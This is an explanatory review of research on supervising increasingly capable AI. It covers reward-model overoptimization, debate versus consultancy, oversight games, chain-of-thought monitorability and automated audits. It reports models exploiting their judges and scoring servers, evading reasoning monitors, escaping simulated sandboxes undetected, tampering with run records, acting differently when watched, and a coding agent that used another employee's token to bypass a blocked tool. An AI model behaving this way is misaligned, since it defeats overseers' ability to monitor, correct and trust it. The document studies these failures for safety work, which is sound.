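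Researchers can calculate PGR only because they have the true labels. People supervising a superhuman model on tasks they can't check would have no ceiling to compare it with. They could see how often the student disagreed with them, but a disagreement might mean that it had corrected their mistake or made its own.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that a developer can't always tell whether a student will beat its supervisor, even with more unlabelled data. Their analysis covers students that learn in a simple linear way. For one important class of these, the student's error is the error it would make with perfect labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it absorbs. If the error with perfect labels is 2 and the supervisor's error is 5, a student that absorbs 1 has an error of 3 and beats its supervisor, while one that absorbs 4 has an error of 6 and does worse.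 Li and Cai constructed two situations in which everything a developer could observe without true labels was identical, but the student beat a given supervisor in one and lost to it in the other.

They also found that a limited number of true labels can settle the question, and that the number needed depends on how much the existing evidence leaves unresolved rather than on the size of the student model. Developers could get such labels by paying experts to study a few cases at length, or by waiting to see how some decisions turn out. Where neither is possible, developers would have to trust that the student had learned what they meant.

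## AI judges: reward models, debate and oversight games

Unlike the supervisor in most weak-to-strong experiments, a reward model keeps scoring new outputs while the language model trains, so the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Optimising against a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can push a model towards high scores from a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against one of these smaller reward models,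 the proxy, and tracked how the gold score changed.

They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the model's answers from where they started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly that gain erodes, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β).

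Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and the peak gold score of 1, while picking the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and a gold score of 0.75. A developer who watched only the proxy score would generate about 150 times as many answers and select a worse one. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

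Random errors in the proxy would not normally produce this fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, about half of each gain in the score is a real gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but does not drop. For quality to drop, the proxy has to be systematically wrong about answers unlike those it trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

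The turn in these curves comes from optimizing one model harder, as in the example by Shapira and colleagues where sycophancy fell and then rose, not from making the model more capable. To test the effect of capability, the researchers compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters under the same proxy. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from training, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If larger models were better at exploiting their judge, the larger one should have peaked sooner.

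Two model sizes are limited evidence, and neither model could deliberately manipulate a reward model. Gao and colleagues thought future systems might be able to, and warned that the paper's formulas could then fail.

The reward model's size had a much clearer effect. With a larger reward model, the gold score peaked higher and then fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The researchers also calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, the benefit of periodically retraining the reward model on fresh labels grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from two rounds to four therefore helps as much as going from one to two. These results favour an overseer that improves along with the model.

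A developer would still have to find the peak, which the researchers could see only because they had the gold score. Outside the laboratory, the nearest substitute for that score is fresh human judgment, which has the errors that Wen and colleagues measured. The experiment leaves those errors out because the researchers defined whatever the gold model preferred as correct.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports the basic result for methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which fits the view that greater capability removes crude failures. However, correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation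 and may have made it worse.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same sequence in current systems. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality. Later, the model produces unfamiliar kinds of output whose scores depend mostly on superficial features, and it typically looks good under evaluation rather than failing outright. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far developers can optimize a model with a given amount of preference data before the score stops being a safe guide, a question most earlier work had left aside.

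### Sudden drops in simulated traffic

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) varied capability far more widely, but in small reinforcement learning agents rather than language models. In simulation, the agents controlled cars in traffic, set social distancing rules in an epidemic, gave insulin to a diabetic patient or played the video game Riverraid. In each of nine cases, the researchers trained agents with a fixed, flawed formula as the judge and measured their performance on the true goal. The largest agents had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

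In one traffic case, the true goal was to keep commutes short, but the formula rewarded high average speed. Small agents learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents kept the car stopped on the ramp. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 cars travel at 60 km/h, and letting one more car in slows everyone to 50 km/h. Merging then gives an average speed of 50 km/h. Blocking the ramp gives 57 km/h, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive, because one stationary car lowers the average only slightly.

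The true score fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The results seem to have depended on the kind of flaw.

| Flaw in the formula | Cases | True score fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure of the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 | 1 |

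Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A judge that scores the right things in the wrong proportions still penalises an agent for neglecting any of them, while one that measures speed instead of commuting time gives the agent no reason to move the stranded car.

This is good evidence that a more capable system can do worse under a fixed judge without persuading anyone. It supports only the claim that supervision eventually gets harder, though, because Pan and colleagues report a fall in the true score but no earlier period in which larger agents did better. The fall was also hard to foresee, because the flawed and true scores were strongly correlated in most cases, and a developer who extrapolated from small agents would have missed the change.

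The true score did not always fall as agents grew. In one version of Riverraid, the formula rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and collected more points, so both scores improved together. In another version, the formula gave too little weight to smooth flying. With that same formula, the true score did not fall as agents grew, but it rose and then fell when the researchers trained an agent for longer.

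The agents of 2022 found their exploits by trial and error. By April 2026, the copies of Claude that Anthropic assigned to weak-to-strong research were exploiting their scoring server in ways the researchers had not predicted. This suggests that such exploitation persisted as AI systems became able to understand what their developers wanted.

### Debate and consultancy

A fixed judge is easy to exploit partly because nobody points out its mistakes as it makes them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy. Two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions.

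Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate and consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters and consultants could read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judges saw only their arguments, at most 900 words over three rounds. A software tool marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, which kept debaters from passing off invented quotations. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

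| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate brought people's accuracy close to that of readers who had the whole story, which the researchers expected to be at least 89%. The model judges remained well below the roughly 92% scored by a model that could read the text.

The researchers then made the speakers more persuasive, mostly by generating several arguments and having a model pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. In debate, this made judges more accurate. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. In consultancy, similar optimisation helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one, and judges became less accurate.

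Whether more persuasive models make supervision harder can depend on whether anyone argues against them, which rarely happens today. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy, who hears only one side. It also notes that in earlier experiments with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

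The size of debate's advantage depends on how often consultants defend the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues had them do so half the time, far more often than a good model would choose to. Suppose human judges in consultancy accept 90% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones. These rates are invented, but they match the reported accuracy of 78%. If the consultant were wrong only 5% of the time, the judges' accuracy would be about 89%, as good as in debate. The undetected failure rate would be 1.7%, because most of the judges' mistakes would be rejections of right answers.

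*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) partly addressed this by letting the models choose which answer to defend. Judges still accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy. When the researchers assigned the answers at random, debate beat consultancy on every task.

Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On tasks where everyone had the same information, the results were mixed, so a judge may gain nothing from listening to stronger models. This is a serious limitation for supervising superhuman systems, because verified quotations can supply facts a judge lacks but won't help a judge who has all the facts follow the reasoning.

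Debate appears to be safer than advice from a single consultant, though not always better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged claims about Covid and climate. A consultant with the right answer improved their accuracy, while one with the wrong answer reduced it sharply. Debate gave smaller gains but steadier results, especially for Qwen, the weaker judge. GPT-4o did better with a stronger consultant than with a weaker one, whereas both swayed Qwen about equally. In debates, GPT-4o's accuracy depended partly on whether the correct side spoke first.

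A judge must also be able to act on an objection. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), models bargained over a used car priced at $12,600. The seller had instructions to hide a fault that would cost about $6,000 to repair, and a third model warned the buyer whenever it detected concealment. Buyers walked away more often after warnings, but the less capable ones often failed to turn a warning into a fair counter-offer and still accepted bad deals. A weak judge could likewise hear a decisive objection and fail to act on it, although these buyers were negotiating rather than judging a debate.

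### Ratings for overseers and their opponents

Khan and Kenton tested only a few judges. Engels and colleagues compared about 15 models, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to a version of GPT-4o, as both overseers and opponents in their four oversight games. In Debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponents. In Mafia, a party game, the overseers are five villagers who try to work out which of the six players is secretly the Mafia before that player eliminates too many of them.

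Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The Elo system comes from chess and turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal rating, a 24% chance against one rated 200 points higher, and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher.

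The researchers then asked how these ratings depend on general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena. They expected three phases. Below some level of ability, a model can't really play the game, and small improvements don't change its rating. Above that level, its rating rises linearly with general ability. Eventually it plays as well as possible, and further improvements don't raise its rating.

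The researchers found all three phases in a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The researchers asked models to write programs that play the game. The weakest models often failed to follow the rules, mid-level models did steadily better as their ability increased, and the strongest reliably used the winning strategy.

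With a fixed overseer, supervision never gets easier in this theory. As the opponent becomes more capable, its rating stays flat, then rises, then levels off, and the overseer's chance of winning falls only while that rating is rising. The theory has no easier phase partly because the games leave out well-meaning models that misunderstand a request, which is the kind of failure that is supposed to become rarer. Opponents in the games always have instructions to defeat the overseer.

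If the overseer also improves, the outcome depends on whose rating rises faster. In Mafia, both ratings rose roughly linearly with general ability, but the villagers' rose more steeply. In Debate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the judges' rating rose while the debaters' stayed about level. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, while on a fourth neither rating changed much. Both games therefore favour the overseer more as models of equal ability improve together.

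Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, which should lower the debaters' rating as opponents. Engels and colleagues' result differs a little. The debaters' rating stayed level, which suggests that their strength made little difference to accuracy and that accuracy depended mainly on the judge. Khan's debaters had a tool for verifying quotations and presented the most persuasive of many arguments, so they may have been better able to turn skill into evidence. Either result is better for supervision than the fall in accuracy under consultancy.

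### When one side stops improving first

Under the three-phase theory, a turning point can occur if both sides improve and one reaches its limit before the other. In the invented example below, the overseer and its opponent always have the same general ability. The overseer gains two points in the game for each point of general ability, but stops improving once general ability reaches 1,400. The opponent gains only one point for the same increase, but keeps improving past 1,400.

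| General ability of both | Overseer's rating | Opponent's rating | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 36% |
| 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,300 | 64% |
| 1,400 | 1,800 | 1,500 | 85% |
| 1,600 | 1,800 | 1,700 | 64% |
| 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 36% |

Supervision gets easier until the overseer reaches its limit, then gets harder. The overseer's limit causes this reversal, and nothing about the opponent changes at that point. A developer who saw only the first three rows would conclude that the overseer was winning, and measuring the opponent's progress more carefully would not help them predict the reversal.

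Supervision could just as easily get harder and then easier, if the opponent improves faster at first but reaches its limit sooner. If the overseer improves faster and the opponent reaches its limit first, supervision keeps getting easier until the overseer also stops improving. The outcome depends on the task, particularly on whether an overseer can become perfect at checking before an opponent becomes perfect at deceiving.

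### Nested oversight

Engels and colleagues also studied how a weak overseer might supervise a much stronger model through intermediate ones. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the target. The capability gap is smaller at each step, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

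Suppose the target's general ability is 400 points above the first overseer's, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The table, calculated from the win formula, compares a game that is even between models of equal ability with one that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage.

| Number of steps | Even game | Overseer has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
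| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

In the even game, dividing the gap into steps only adds opportunities to fail. When the overseer has the advantage, two steps are better than one, but further steps do more harm than good. Engels and colleagues found the same general pattern. In games that favour the overseer, more steps become worthwhile as the gap in general ability widens. Nested oversight therefore helps only if the overseer already has an advantage.

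Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines from their games to estimate success against a target 400 points stronger, with the best number of steps. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate (51.4% in another version of the paper), 13.5% for Mafia and about 10% or less for the other two games. Even the Debate figure is poor, because a judge choosing between the two sides at random would succeed 50% of the time. In their summary of the work, the researchers note that success falls quickly, nearing zero by a gap of about 1,000 points.

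These estimates come from extending the lines far beyond the data. The researchers list models with Chatbot Arena ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a range of 274 points, so no two were 400 points apart. The calculation also assumes that neither side ever reaches its limit, which rules out the kind of turning point in the example above. Engels and colleagues also suspect that some models did not fit the curve in the counting game because Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect users' tastes rather than ability.

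The researchers also told the opponents to deceive but did not train them to, so the results may understate how well a trained model could deceive. In Debate, they assumed that the two debaters would compete. If both debaters preferred the same wrong answer, they could cooperate to mislead the judge instead of exposing the error.

The calculation for nested oversight has a similar weakness. It multiplies the steps' chances of success as if they were independent, but the researchers simulated only single steps. A mistake at one step could put an untrustworthy model in charge of the next, and models that share blind spots could all miss the same fault. Before using the method, developers would need to measure the two slopes for the oversight they plan to use, testing it against opponents trained to defeat it.

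## How much models' written reasoning reveals

In the games that Engels and colleagues studied, an overseer could rely only on its opponent's moves and arguments. Developers of the strongest models often have more evidence, because these models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described this text as a unique opportunity to catch an intention to misbehave. They expected monitoring to miss some misbehaviour, and warned that the opportunity may be fragile and may depend on how developers build their models.

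According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier agent review another's actions and the reasoning behind them. Written reasoning is one part of the evidence an overseer can use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell, from any available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

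A model's written reasoning reveals more about how it reached an answer when the model needs that reasoning to get there. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model an algebra problem in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its working to 20%, it arrived at 6% and chose a wrong option, so its answer depended on the written steps. Across the whole set of algebra problems, the model gave a different answer with reasoning than without it more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.

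A monitor has a chance to read a model's harmful plan if the model can't carry it out without writing down the steps. Otherwise, the text may leave the plan out or give some other reason for it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The attacks therefore don't seem to have depended on the justification that the targets were simulated.

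### A peak at 13 billion parameters

Lanham and colleagues also measured how reliance on written reasoning changes with model size. They used the family of Anthropic models, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, that Ganguli and colleagues had tested for bias. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks with and without reasoning first. If the reasoning changed a model's answers more often, the researchers took this as a sign that the model relied on it more.

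On six of the eight benchmarks, the model with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning most. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and the researchers suspected that they could not yet use it. Larger models could often answer without it. The researchers concluded that models seem to produce faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that reflects how they really reached their answers, only when their ability on a task is neither too low nor too high. Few results in this field come so close to the claimed pattern of supervision getting easier and then harder.

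The peak did not appear on addition problems, where reliance fell as models grew and was lower for easier sums at any given size. But the researchers had to leave out the two smallest models, which did not consistently answer with a whole number. An early rise might have shown up among those models, so the addition results are weaker evidence against a peak than they look.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) found a problem with the rising side of the curve. A weak model that can't answer a question may pick the same letter every time. Its answer then stays the same with or without reasoning, so the test wrongly scores it like a strong model that already knew the answer.

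To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without reasoning, and measured how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided the original score by this figure:

normalised score = (share of answers that reasoning leaves unchanged) / (share of letters that shuffling leaves unchanged)

The table works this out for three imaginary models on questions with four options. A higher score is supposed to mean less faithful reasoning.

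| Model | Unchanged by reasoning | Unchanged by shuffling | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 25% | 4 |

On the original measure, the model that always picks A looks just like the one that knows everything. The correction separates them.

Bentham and colleagues applied both measures to open models. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the original measure showed a similar peak in reliance, but at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. After the correction, the peak was much flatter. None of the Pythia models beat random guessing on every benchmark, so much of the apparent rise in faithfulness came from models that were guessing in different ways. Llama 2 relied on its reasoning less and less from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion on both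 measures, so any peak must lie below 7 billion. The FLAN-T5 models showed no trend on their own.

So there is no general turning point at 13 billion parameters. The peak Anthropic originally found might still be real, because its models are proprietary, so Bentham and colleagues could not check whether the small ones favoured certain answer letters.

They also doubted that the measure captures faithfulness at all, because after the correction a model's score closely tracked its accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Before the correction, the two were almost unrelated (R² = 0.025). The table suggests that the correction itself ties the score to knowledge, since any model that ignores the content of the options scores 1 and a model that knows all the answers scores 4. The objection is a good reason not to read the score as a measure of dishonesty, but it doesn't show that the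 original measure was only measuring accuracy.

Comparisons with human judgment cast more doubt on the original measure. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested detectors of unfaithful reasoning on examples that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. A standard test that removes steps from the reasoning, closely related to Lanham's, tended to rate unfaithful examples as more faithful than faithful ones. Each detector's score is how often it would rank an unfaithful example as more suspect than a faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. Treating a wrong final answer as the sign of unfaithful reasoning scored 0.696, which matched or beat every purpose-built metric, because 69% of the unfaithful reasoning led to wrong answers. A language model asked to judge the reasoning scored 0.782 overall, but it scored 0.830 on right answers and only 0.679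 on wrong ones, where an overseer needs it most.

Unfaithful reasoning occurs mostly in failures according to these labels, but goes with success according to Bentham's corrected score, so the two approaches must be measuring different things. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also found that higher accuracy did not necessarily bring more faithful reasoning, and that a substantial share of stronger models' reasoning was still unfaithful.

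Lanham's peak still supports a modest point about how difficult a task is relative to the model. A model that can't do a task at all gains nothing from writing out steps, a more capable model may need them, and an even more capable one may not. The peak depends on both the model and the task, and it should move to harder tasks as models improve.

### Gains that come early in training

A monitor can learn from reasoning that the model did not strictly need, if the text mentions what influenced the answer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested this in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* by planting hints in questions and having a monitor, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, read the reasoning to detect their influence. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of influenced answers it caught by the share of other answers it correctly cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores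 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

The researchers further trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, by rewarding outputs that passed automatic checks. Each training run used data from mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or a mixture of these. Earlier work, including a December 2025 study by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, had found that monitorability often improves early in such training and then levels off or declines. Guan and colleagues had also found that the length of the reasoning had an important effect on monitorability.

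| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are somewhat overstated, because Xiong and colleagues used the best result from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements will usually beat the starting point. The differences between kinds of data are still informative. When they added a final stage of instruction-following training to models already trained on everything else, the 4-billion-parameter model's best score rose from 0.542 to 0.639, and the smaller model's rose from 0.420 to 0.566.

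The models kept getting better at the tasks in most training runs, but their ability was only weakly and inconsistently linked to monitorability. For the smaller model, ability and monitorability rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. For the larger model, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in code. So at this scale, a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be easier or harder to monitor.

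The gains also had little to do with models needing their reasoning more. Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to more predictable responses and closer attention to the question. They found that monitorability was lower on harder tasks, while Lanham and colleagues had found that models relied more on their reasoning for harder sums. These findings are compatible, since a model can write out a long calculation that it needs and still not mention a hint.

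Neither of these models is close to the frontier, and a rise and fall during training is different from one across increasingly capable models. The best evidence on the strongest models comes from government and company tests.

### AISI's measurements in 2026

AISI followed up its May forecast by tracking several of the relevant properties in its pre-release tests of models, and Taylor and colleagues published the results on 2 December. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, gives the main figures.

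| Property | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written steps, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes at most | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Leaving specified content out of the reasoning on request | Less able | More able, but not reliably over very long reasoning |
| Attempts to leave a simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model code-named Derwent) |

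The mathematics result bears most directly on whether models need to write their reasoning down. The times are estimates of how long a strong competition student would take, and AISI's test doesn't show how long the model took. A separate estimate, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, uses a wider set of tasks and supports the size of the jump. It finds that the tasks Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning are between 8 minutes and an hour long, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra passed 7 minutes, and perhaps 30, within months.

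Models' control over their written reasoning also changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented frontier models' low control as reassuring. By September, Forkast reports, control on OpenAI's measure had risen from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra when their reasoning was equally long. When testers told the models to evade oversight, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's attempts but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

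OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. But OpenAI had seen no evidence that Astra hides a second meaning inside innocent-looking text. That fits a 2023 finding by Lanham that rewording a model's reasoning barely affected the model's accuracy, which suggested that the useful information was in the plain meaning of the words.

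The monitor in AISI's sandbox test saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. The 45% rate of undetected escapes for Mythos 5.2 excludes the runs in which the model refused. Those were 64% of the total, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The 45% also comes from the least protected of the simulated sandboxes and from a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

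The figure also combines two abilities, escaping and avoiding detection. Suppose an earlier model escapes in 20% of its attempts and the monitor misses 70% of those escapes, while a newer model escapes in 90% and the monitor misses half. The share of attempts that end in an undetected escape rises from 14% to 45%, even though the monitor has become better at catching escapes. AISI's result could therefore reflect better escaping, worse monitoring or both. The combined figure is the right measure for someone who wants to keep the model in the sandbox, but it is a weaker guide to whether the monitor is getting worse. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations.

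Derwent, the newest model AISI tested, complicates the trend because it scored lower than Mythos 5.2, though still well above the earlier models. AISI has not disclosed who made Derwent, so outsiders can't compare its general capability with Mythos 5.2's or tell whether its training explains the lower score.

AISI also reported signs that some models behave differently when they suspect a test or a monitor. OpenAI similarly found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. Google DeepMind stated that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions. The decline therefore extends beyond one company or one set of tests.

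AISI measured models' control over their reasoning only when testers gave the models explicit instructions, and it has no figure for how often models withhold things in ordinary use. Its findings also do not form a single curve, because the largest changes in mathematics and in the sandbox test come from different companies' models. The results compare recent models with earlier ones but do not identify the capability level at which monitoring was easiest. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves.

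Monitoring still worked when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. According to 凤凰网科技, their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

A decline in monitorability doesn't have to mean more undetected failures, because models may be getting safer at the same time, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. But monitorability fell very steeply in OpenAI's evasion test. If a monitor used to miss 2% of sabotage attempts and now misses 89%, attempts have to become about 45 times rarer to keep the number of undetected attempts the same. The test only applies to models told to evade monitoring, though, and nobody has shown that monitors miss anything like 89% of what models do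 unprompted.

### Capability or developers' choices?

Some of the decline comes with greater capability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how each stage of development affects two proxies for monitorability, a model's ability to reason without writing and its control over what it writes. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing. Developers can't easily reverse this effect, because the only sure way is to start from a worse model.

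The network's design, which developers choose, also affects how well a model reasons without writing its steps down. OpenAI found that some architectural changes improved this unwritten reasoning. Redwood Research (2026) warns that designs with hidden reasoning, or hidden communication between agents, could rapidly make monitoring much harder. It asks companies to publish externally verified information about how much of either their designs allow. Outsiders would need that information to tell whether a jump like Astra's came from a better base model, a different design or both.

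Models' control over their written reasoning looks more like a product of later training. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase it. Developers could change either, but reinforcement learning is now a major source of capability, so abandoning it would make models much less capable. Changing the data may sacrifice less capability. Xiong and colleagues raised monitorability by changing the mixture of tasks, but they used only small models and did not test whether the improvement holds when a model is told to conceal something.

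Instruction-following, the models' most helpful ability, could also make oversight harder, as it may with persuasion. A model that follows instructions better may also be better at leaving things out of its reasoning when told to. Nobody has yet tested whether this explains the rise in models' control over their reasoning.

Finding misbehaviour in models' written reasoning would matter less if models reported it themselves. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models a tool for doing so. When using the tool was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted a report, and they reported no high-severity cases under any condition. However, these models had not been specially trained to report themselves, and Golchin and Wetter cite other work in which such training reduced undetected scheming.

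For now, long tasks give overseers some protection. If planning an act of sabotage would take a skilled person three hours of thought, a model that can do only 40 minutes' worth of that thinking without writing will have to put some of the plan into text. Another jump like the last, from 6 minutes to 40, would take models to about four and a half hours. The comparison is rough because solving mathematics problems differs from planning sabotage, but it shows how quickly models can stop needing written reasoning for a task. Models are also taking on longer tasks, and if task length grows faster than the ability to reason without writing, monitors could still have plenty of reasoning to read.

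## Tests and audits of released models

Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the overseer sees the model in situations where it might misbehave. Those situations are rare in ordinary use, so developers create them in tests before a release and compare the results with those of earlier models. These comparisons are the closest available record of how the strongest models have changed, but companies run them to decide whether a model is safe to release, not to measure how the difficulty of supervision changes with capability.

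### How an automated audit works

Anthropic's main test, the automated behavioural audit, uses two models to examine a third. An investigator model stages a scenario from a short description. It can write the released model's instructions, play the user, supply files and tools, and rewind the conversation to try something else. The released model responds as it would to a customer. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen traits, including deception, sycophancy and reckless use of tools. It scores unwanted traits from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

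Anthropic describes a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 was working as a coding agent and had to submit a change for review, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. The model searched the system and found another employee's access token. In its reasoning, it described using the token as "ethically questionable", but it used the token to submit the change.

The judge scores each transcript on nearly every trait, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. The averages therefore depend heavily on which scenarios Anthropic chose, and the company considers them useful mainly for comparing models.

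An audit of this kind can easily miss rare behaviour. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5, it found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a fault appears once in 10,000 opportunities, and each of the roughly 2,900 sessions in that model's audit offers one opportunity, the audit would have about a 25% chance of catching the fault at all. Investigators improve those odds by choosing situations likely to tempt the model, but this only helps with temptations that somebody has thought of.

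Testing also has a gap in long sessions. Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, and found no reason to hold it back. The most worrying behaviour appeared later, in monitored use by staff. Anthropic said that an investigator model has difficulty simulating a very long working session realistically, and that the 24-hour limit had encouraged testers to look for the most blatant faults. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, the company acknowledged that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, had caught several recent incidents. It also said that its tests had limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together.

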